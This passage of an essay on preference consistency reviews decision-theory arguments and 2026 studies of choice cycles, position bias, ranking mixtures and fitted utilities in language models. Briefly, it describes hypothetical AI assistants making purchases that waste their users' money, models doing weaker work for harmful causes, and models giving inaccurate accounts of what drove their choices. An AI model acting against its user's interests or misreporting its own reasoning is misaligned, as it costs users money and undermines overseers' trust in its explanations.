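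The rule leaves two options unranked when a person's choices between them conflict, but it treats a repeated mistake as a preference. When the car buyer compared her original three cars in pairs, she took A over B, B over C and C over A, and she would take B from all three. She never takes C when B is available, or A when C is available, so the rule ranks B above C and C above A. It leaves A and B unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available. But if a star is worth $600 to her, A is the best car and C is the worst, and the rule has ranked C above A.

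Rare choices can also have too much influence. Suppose that in 100 choices an agent takes x over y 49 times, y over z 49 times, z over x once, and y once when all three are available. The ranking x, y, z fits 98 of these choices and minimises the swaps index, but Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks z above x because the agent never chose x when z was available. Apesteguia and Ballester use a similar case to argue for considering all the data, not only the choices in which both of the options being compared were available. Bernheim and Rangel's rule may also leave every option unranked if the agent occasionally errs on every pair.

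This approach suits an adviser who doesn't want to tell people they are wrong about their own lives. It still depends on an assumption about goals, because respecting someone's choices is good for them only if they tend to choose what they want. The agent that always works against its own goal would be better off if nobody respected its choices.

### Whether inconsistent agents become consistent

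An observer who doesn't know what an agent wants may still be able to predict how its preferences will change. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay about the twitching creature, accepts that any behaviour could be consistent with some set of wants, but argues that what matters is the agent's actual wants. Suppose two parked cars each contain a couple. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the arguing couple to eventually agree and drive off.

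Grace also imagines a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays more than at the start and can no longer go to the classes. Perhaps the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and to save money, and weighs the two differently each time, it is giving away money it would rather keep and so has a reason to change.

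According to Grace, pressure to be consistent can also come from outside the system. Designers may correct an inconsistent system or keep only the versions that do well, and consistent competitors may beat it. Designers may also want to change a system that is consistent by its own standards. For example, if you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your assistant then buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays, the two of you have wasted money.

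Grace expects most of these changes to be small. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start preferring some elaborate sequence of trades. It would then waste less and pursue its goals more effectively, as a company does better with one chief executive than with three who take turns and reverse each other's decisions. Grace presents these claims as guesses, and they are plausible.

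She has also asked whether an inconsistent agent has as much reason to become less consistent. The agent that pays for three swaps ends up where it began, with 3 coins fewer. It preferred the result of each swap to what it had before, but it would also prefer to have the coins back. Its preferences support the conclusion we naturally draw, that one of the swaps was a mistake, but they also support the conclusion that losing 3 coins must be good, since every swap was an improvement. If the agent accepts that any number of coins is as good as any other, it will not see the loss as a reason to remove the cycle in its preferences or to avoid acquiring more cycles.

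There is some reason to favour the usual conclusion. If the agent stopped caring about coins, it would still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If it reversed one of those preferences instead, both conflicts would disappear. But this matters only to an agent that already wants to be consistent. An agent that wants more coins has a more direct reason to stop trading, though it could just refuse the next offer and keep its cyclic preferences.

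AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions that roughly have to hold before possible losses would make an agent more consistent, if nobody else intervenes:

- The agent can detect the inconsistency.
- The likely losses are large enough for it to make the problem a priority.
- It treats the losses as a reason to become consistent, and doesn't conclude that losing is good.
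- It is able to change its preferences.

Each condition can fail. The car buyer may never compare her three choices, and she may not care if the cars differ by only a few dollars. The self-torturer sees his problem clearly and still wants the next payment. People often adjust when losses are obvious and immediate, as they did in two of the trading experiments on preference reversals. But the change may not last when nobody exploits them, and most of the Cornell students' cycles had returned within a few weeks.

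Other pressures can work against consistency. Grace notes that people have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years, and that apparent inconsistency may sometimes have been useful, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal. A bounded agent may also gain more from a flexible rule of thumb than it loses through the cycles the rule produces. She therefore concludes only that some pressure towards consistency, of unknown strength, acts on agents that have something like preferences.

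Even if an agent were under strong pressure to make its preferences consistent, an observer would be unsure what it would want afterwards. Mr. S, for example, could end his losses by coming to prefer any one of the three posts to the other two.

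## Inconsistent choices in language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are convenient subjects for experiments on choice. Researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times in exactly the same words. If each question starts a new conversation, the model has no memory of its earlier answers, so it can't learn from the test or grow tired of it. Inferring a preference cycle from a choice cycle requires that the agent stay the same between choices, which is much easier to ensure with a language model than with birds or students.

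Randomness is also easier to examine in language models. A model writes text in small pieces called tokens. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a separate step draws one at random. Researchers with access to these probabilities can look up how likely the model is to answer "A" instead of estimating this from repeated answers. Researchers often use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one option over another, which leaves open whether the model wants anything.

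### Fewer cycles in more capable models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They fitted a random utility model with one fixed utility for each outcome and independent noise, so they treated any cycle in a language model's choices as a result of noise. More capable models chose in cycles less often and had stronger preferences.

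These choices had no consequences, because the models never received what they chose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out their choices. In one experiment, each model chose between two questions, most of them from Quora, and then answered the one it had picked. In another, it chose between two professional work tasks and began the chosen one. The researchers stopped the work after 300 tokens, but the model had no information about this limit when it chose. The researchers then counted how many groups of three options produced a cycle. Models that scored higher on a published index of test results tended to produce fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 in the question experiment.

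Fewer cycles need not mean more orderly rankings. Suppose a model ranks all its options transitively but goes against its ranking with probability e in every choice. Three choices between three options then form a cycle with probability

e(1 − e).

A model with a transitive ranking that goes against it 30% of the time produces cycles in 21% of sets of three options, and one that does so 10% of the time produces them in 9%. Wang and colleagues also found that preferences were stronger in more capable models (a correlation of 0.51 on the questions). Stronger preferences alone would reduce the number of cycles, so the trend toward fewer cycles in capable models may show only that they choose less randomly.

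### Models that favour one position

Many models show position bias, a tendency to choose the first option they read, or the second, whatever the options are. Wang and colleagues put the two options in random order, so a model that always took the first one would be choosing at random, and a quarter of its groups of three would be cycles. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came close to this on the work tasks, where its fitted bias favoured the first option by 257 to 1.

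When the researchers removed the six models with the strongest bias, the correlation on the questions weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the work tasks, removing seven models left a correlation of only −0.25. With 13 models left, the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.70 and 0.35, so this result is little help in judging whether the trend is real.

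It is also unclear from the study whether general capability or reasoning before answering reduces cycles. The six most capable models could all write out reasoning before answering, while the six models removed from the analysis of the questions all answered immediately. On average, the models that could reason had less than half the position bias of the others on the questions, and about a quarter as much on the work tasks.

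Wang and colleagues consider the results for all 20 models more representative. They think it shouldn't matter whether cycles come from position bias or inconsistent utilities, because the models are "incoherent either way". This is reasonable if the worry is that somebody will exploit a model that makes purchases, since the money is lost whatever the cause.

But the cause matters for working out what the model prefers. A model that always takes the first option has shown no preference between the options themselves, so its cycles aren't evidence of a preference cycle. An observer can predict its next choice from the order alone, and can cancel the bias by asking in both orders. Wang and colleagues remove position bias when they rank the options and measure the strength of preferences, so it is hard to see why the bias should count as part of the model's preferences when they measure consistency.

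### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reject the assumption that each model has one ranking obscured by noise. Their test relies on a simple consequence of that assumption. If A ranks above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is larger than either of the other gaps, so independent noise should reverse that choice least often. Whenever p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least one half, the probabilities should satisfy

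p(A, C) ≥ max[p(A, B), p(B, C)].

This condition is stricter than weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that p(A, C) be at least one half. An agent that chooses A over B and B over C 80% of the time each, but A over C only 60% of the time, violates the stricter condition without producing a cycle of majority choices.

Chawla and colleagues gave seven models every pair from each of four sets of 50 items. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two American cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared repeatedly in four wordings and both orders. For every model on every task, the violations were significantly larger than in data simulated from one ranking with independent noise, even within a single wording and order. The average excess over the simulated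 data was about 9 percentage points for one model on the car dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for another on the cities.

Some violations were full cycles. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such models switch between several transitive rankings, as the agent with three moods did. They fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model's choices on each task. In the formula, ranking k has weight πₖ and gives item i the score θᵢₖ. With probability αₖ the model ignores the scores and tosses a coin:

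p(i, j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)],

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. To test the mixtures, the researchers hid every answer about a fifth of the pairs, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the hidden answers. They repeated this for each fifth. The mixtures usually predicted at least as well as a single ranking, and the largest improvements were on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. This is better evidence than a close fit to known choices, because a description with more rankings will always fit those better.

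However, in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture gives nearly all the weight to one ranking. The researchers had already rejected one ranking with independent noise in those eight cases, so something other than a mixture must explain the violations there. Perhaps the models made more errors on some pairs than on others, which Birnbaum showed can produce the same kind of pattern.

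The labels may also have contributed. Each option had a random letter as its label, but according to the published procedure, the program drew the two letters once per pair and kept them for all the repetitions. A model that tends to favour K over T will lean towards the same option in every repetition of a pair with those labels. The researchers did not repeat their test with the letters held fixed across pairs. The labels can't explain why the mixtures predicted hidden pairs better, because the letters for one pair give no information about the next.

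### The same question with a different answer

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care for others. For example, a model might compare a boy throwing rocks at cows with a student copying a classmate's exam answers. There were six groups of situations, ranging from more to less severe, and each pair appeared in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices.

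The researchers read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly, before the models could reason. They applied three tests to each set.

| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking agrees with at least half the probability in every pair | 36 |
| One ranking agrees with at least 90% of it in every pair | 8 |
| Some mixture of rankings gives exactly these probabilities | 13 |

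Thirty-six of the 60 sets passed the easiest test, far more than we would expect by chance. There are 2,097,152 possible patterns of majority choice for 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them follow a ranking. If the choices leaned one way or the other at random in each pair, we would expect about 0.14 of 60 sets to pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, passing the easiest test in 10 of its 12 sets and the 90% test in six.

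Wasson and colleagues conclude that where the choices have a transitive structure, one ranking usually describes it, and they find little evidence for mixtures. Chawla and colleagues conclude that one ranking is not enough and that mixtures often do better. Both papers use the term "random utility", but Chawla and colleagues mean one ranking with independent noise, while Wasson and colleagues mean any mixture of rankings. The table shows how the tests differ.

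| A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices follow one ranking? | One ranking with independent noise? | Mixture of rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | Yes | No | No |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | No | No | Yes |

An agent can pass the easiest test used by Wasson and colleagues and fail the one used by Chawla and colleagues, as in the second and third rows. So the two papers don't contradict each other about single rankings.

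They also do not directly contradict each other about mixtures. The agent in the third row follows the ranking A, B, C at least 90% of the time in every pair, yet no mixture fits it exactly. A mixture that matched the first two percentages would have to put A above C at least 98% of the time. An agent can therefore fail this test just by being a little less certain about one pair than a mixture would allow. Chawla and colleagues use an easier test, which is whether a mixture predicts hidden choices better than a single ranking does.

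The papers also differ in how they handle wording and order. Wasson and colleagues test each order separately. Chawla and colleagues look for violations in individual wordings and orders, but they fit their mixtures to all the answers together. If a model ranks the items differently under two wordings, the fit may produce two rankings even though the model never switches while the wording stays the same.

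A model that answers immediately can't literally be a mixture that draws a ranking at random and then follows it. The same prompt always gives the same probabilities, and the only random step is the final draw of the answer. Chawla and colleagues say only that models behave as if they had several rankings. A literal mixture is more plausible for models that reason first, because random draws during the reasoning could change how much each consideration affects the answer from one run to the next. Wasson and colleagues did not test any models while they were reasoning.

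### A ranking made by averaging

Reversing the order of the two situations often changed the models' answers. Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for each model and severity group, and in 26 of the 30 comparisons either the ranking or the set of violations differed. In one group, xAI's Grok treated violations of physical care as the worst in one order and as the second least serious in the other.

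Position bias could produce such a reversal. Suppose a model always picks the first situation listed, and the experimenter always lists A before B, A before C and B before C. The model's choices will fit the ranking A, B, C perfectly. If the experimenter reverses every pair, the choices will fit C, B, A instead. With the random orders that Wang and colleagues used, the same bias would produce cycles. Transitive choices can therefore be as misleading as cyclic ones, and asking about each pair in both orders exposes the bias.

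Researchers often average over such effects. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 of its sets, the results looked much more orderly. Four of the five models now followed one majority ranking, and a mixture fitted all four exactly. All four treated violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, much as most people did in an earlier study. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in their individual sets. For Google's Gemini, a mixture fitted the average but none of the 12 individual sets.

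Averaging sets of choices can make a mixture of rankings fit even when none fits any of the sets alone. Suppose a model always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in one order, and always makes the opposite choices in the other order. No mixture fits either set, but the average is 50% for every pair, which an equal mixture of any ranking and its reverse fits exactly. If a mixture does fit every set, one also fits the average, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture.

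Averaging can also create a cycle of majority choices from two transitive rankings. Wasson and colleagues give this example:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 90% | A, B, C |
| Second set | 20% | 90% | 0% | B, C, A |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | None: the majority choices form a cycle |

An average is still useful for estimating how a model will answer across many situations and orders, but it may not describe how the model answers any particular question.

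### Several rankings of the same cities

Chawla and colleagues interpret the different rankings in the car dilemmas as different systems of value. They compare a language model to a parliament because it learns from text by millions of people who disagree, and later training often adds the judgments of many more. They also found several rankings in people's answers. The most common one, with 59% of the weight, tended to protect children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protected people of high status such as doctors and executives.

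But for four of the seven models, Chawla and colleagues also found several rankings of cities by population. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking placed Denver 41st out of 50, while two others, with weights of 29% and 12%, placed it third. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Different values can't explain this, because a city's population doesn't depend on what anyone values. They call it "structured confusion", meaning persistent mistakes about particular cities. In terms of the five premises, the model has failed to work out the answer, like the person who judged cities by whether they had airports.

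The method therefore finds several rankings whether the cause is conflicting values or repeated mistakes. We can look up the right answers about cities but not about moral dilemmas, so finding several rankings for the dilemmas doesn't show that the model has several systems of value. The rankings themselves provide mixed evidence. Chawla and colleagues found a single ranking for Google's Gemma 4 31B, which resembled the most common human one (a correlation of 0.68), but they couldn't make clear moral sense of the rankings they found for the older Gemma 3 12B. They acknowledge that nobody has checked the fitted rankings against independent evidence, such as what the models write while reasoning or what happens inside them.

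### Consistent choices that don't motivate

Consistent choices don't show that an agent has a goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, which included political policies and saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so each model's choices fit a single ranking well.

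They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. The models wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, supposedly for a competition. They were told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won. For half the pieces this was an outcome the model had ranked highly, and for the other half it was one the model had ranked low. Three other models judged the pieces in pairs without knowing which outcome had been promised.

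| Comparison | How often the first piece won | Clear advantage for the first piece, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| With or without an instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The instruction to make an effort shows that the models could have done better work and that the judges would have noticed. Nor did the models simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. When the prompt promised something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which it promised nothing. (The researchers chose harmful causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so this may be a trained reaction, with no weighing of consequences.)

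Zhou and Ackerman report that models did no better when offered a high-ranked outcome than when offered none. The low-ranked outcomes were often good too, since many involved saving lives, so a model that cared about both would do its best for either. But it might well try less hard with nothing at stake, as a person who cared about saving lives might. The fitted utilities predict what these models choose when asked, but not how well they write when the same outcomes are at stake. Other behaviour may be different. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and which requests they refused.

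Utilities fitted to answers to one kind of question may not predict answers to another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate what a person with certain tastes would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model says the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another. It should then also say that the person would be indifferent between the two if the first cost $50 more. Averaged over repeated questions, the models' answers differed substantially, particularly between questions about one item and questions about two. These conflicts can arise even if a model always ranks the flights the same way, so a test for cycles would not detect them.

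Asking a model to explain its choices reveals only a little about how it made them. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between options such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four features. A formula that gave each feature a fixed weight predicted 80.4% of new choices. The models also named the feature that had mattered most, but their answer matched the formula's only about 61% of the time. Errors in the formula may explain some of the mismatch, since it mispredicted about a fifth of the choices. Still, a model's own account is not a reliable way to tell whether a cycle in its choices comes from a rule of thumb or a conflict of values.

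### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

A model's choices also depend on what it takes to be true. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore asked models for medical diagnoses and, separately, for the probability that each patient was ill. Leaving aside the option of deferring the decision, a model that minimises its expected cost should diagnose illness when the probability exceeds

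c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN),

where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN is the cost of missing an illness. If it starts diagnosing illness at 20%, it is treating a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. The models were partly consistent by this standard, but they were poor at describing the costs their decisions implied and at adopting different costs on request. The method assumes that a model acts on the probability it reports. If it says 20% but acts as though the figure were 50%, the same decisions imply that it treats the two errors as equally bad.

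In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to estimate both the preferences of language models and how well the models act on them. The models played three games in which helping a partner or the environment could cost the player money. A low contribution might mean that the player gives little weight to others' interests, or that it failed to account for later rounds. Their formula therefore has one set of numbers for the weight the player gives to its own money, its partner's money, inequality and the environment, and another for failings such as ignoring later rounds, repeating the previous move and choosing at random.

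Estimating both sets of numbers together predicted choices in new scenarios better than assuming either that the models planned perfectly or that they had exactly the preferences the researchers had told them to have. Estimates from one game also helped to predict choices in the others. Standard questionnaires were a worse guide. When the models had no instructions about what to value, their questionnaire answers suggested that they valued a partner's money about as much as their own, but in the games they gave it almost no weight.

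Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making, and no record of behaviour could do so without further assumptions. One of their assumptions is that the player never systematically favours the actions it values least, which rules out an agent that works against its own goals. They also assume, before looking at any data, that careful planning is more likely than carelessness. Their formula gives every outcome a single number, so it can't represent a preference cycle and has to attribute any cycle to a failing. Its successful predictions support the combination of preferences and failings, but don't show that the formula has divided the behaviour between them correctly.

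The researchers could partly check the estimates because they knew what they had told each model to value. The estimates broadly followed the instructions but varied between games. When the models were told to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment was 98% in a game about avoiding a shared loss, but 42% in a game about using up a shared resource. Someone who saw only the second game would have concluded that these models cared mostly about something else.
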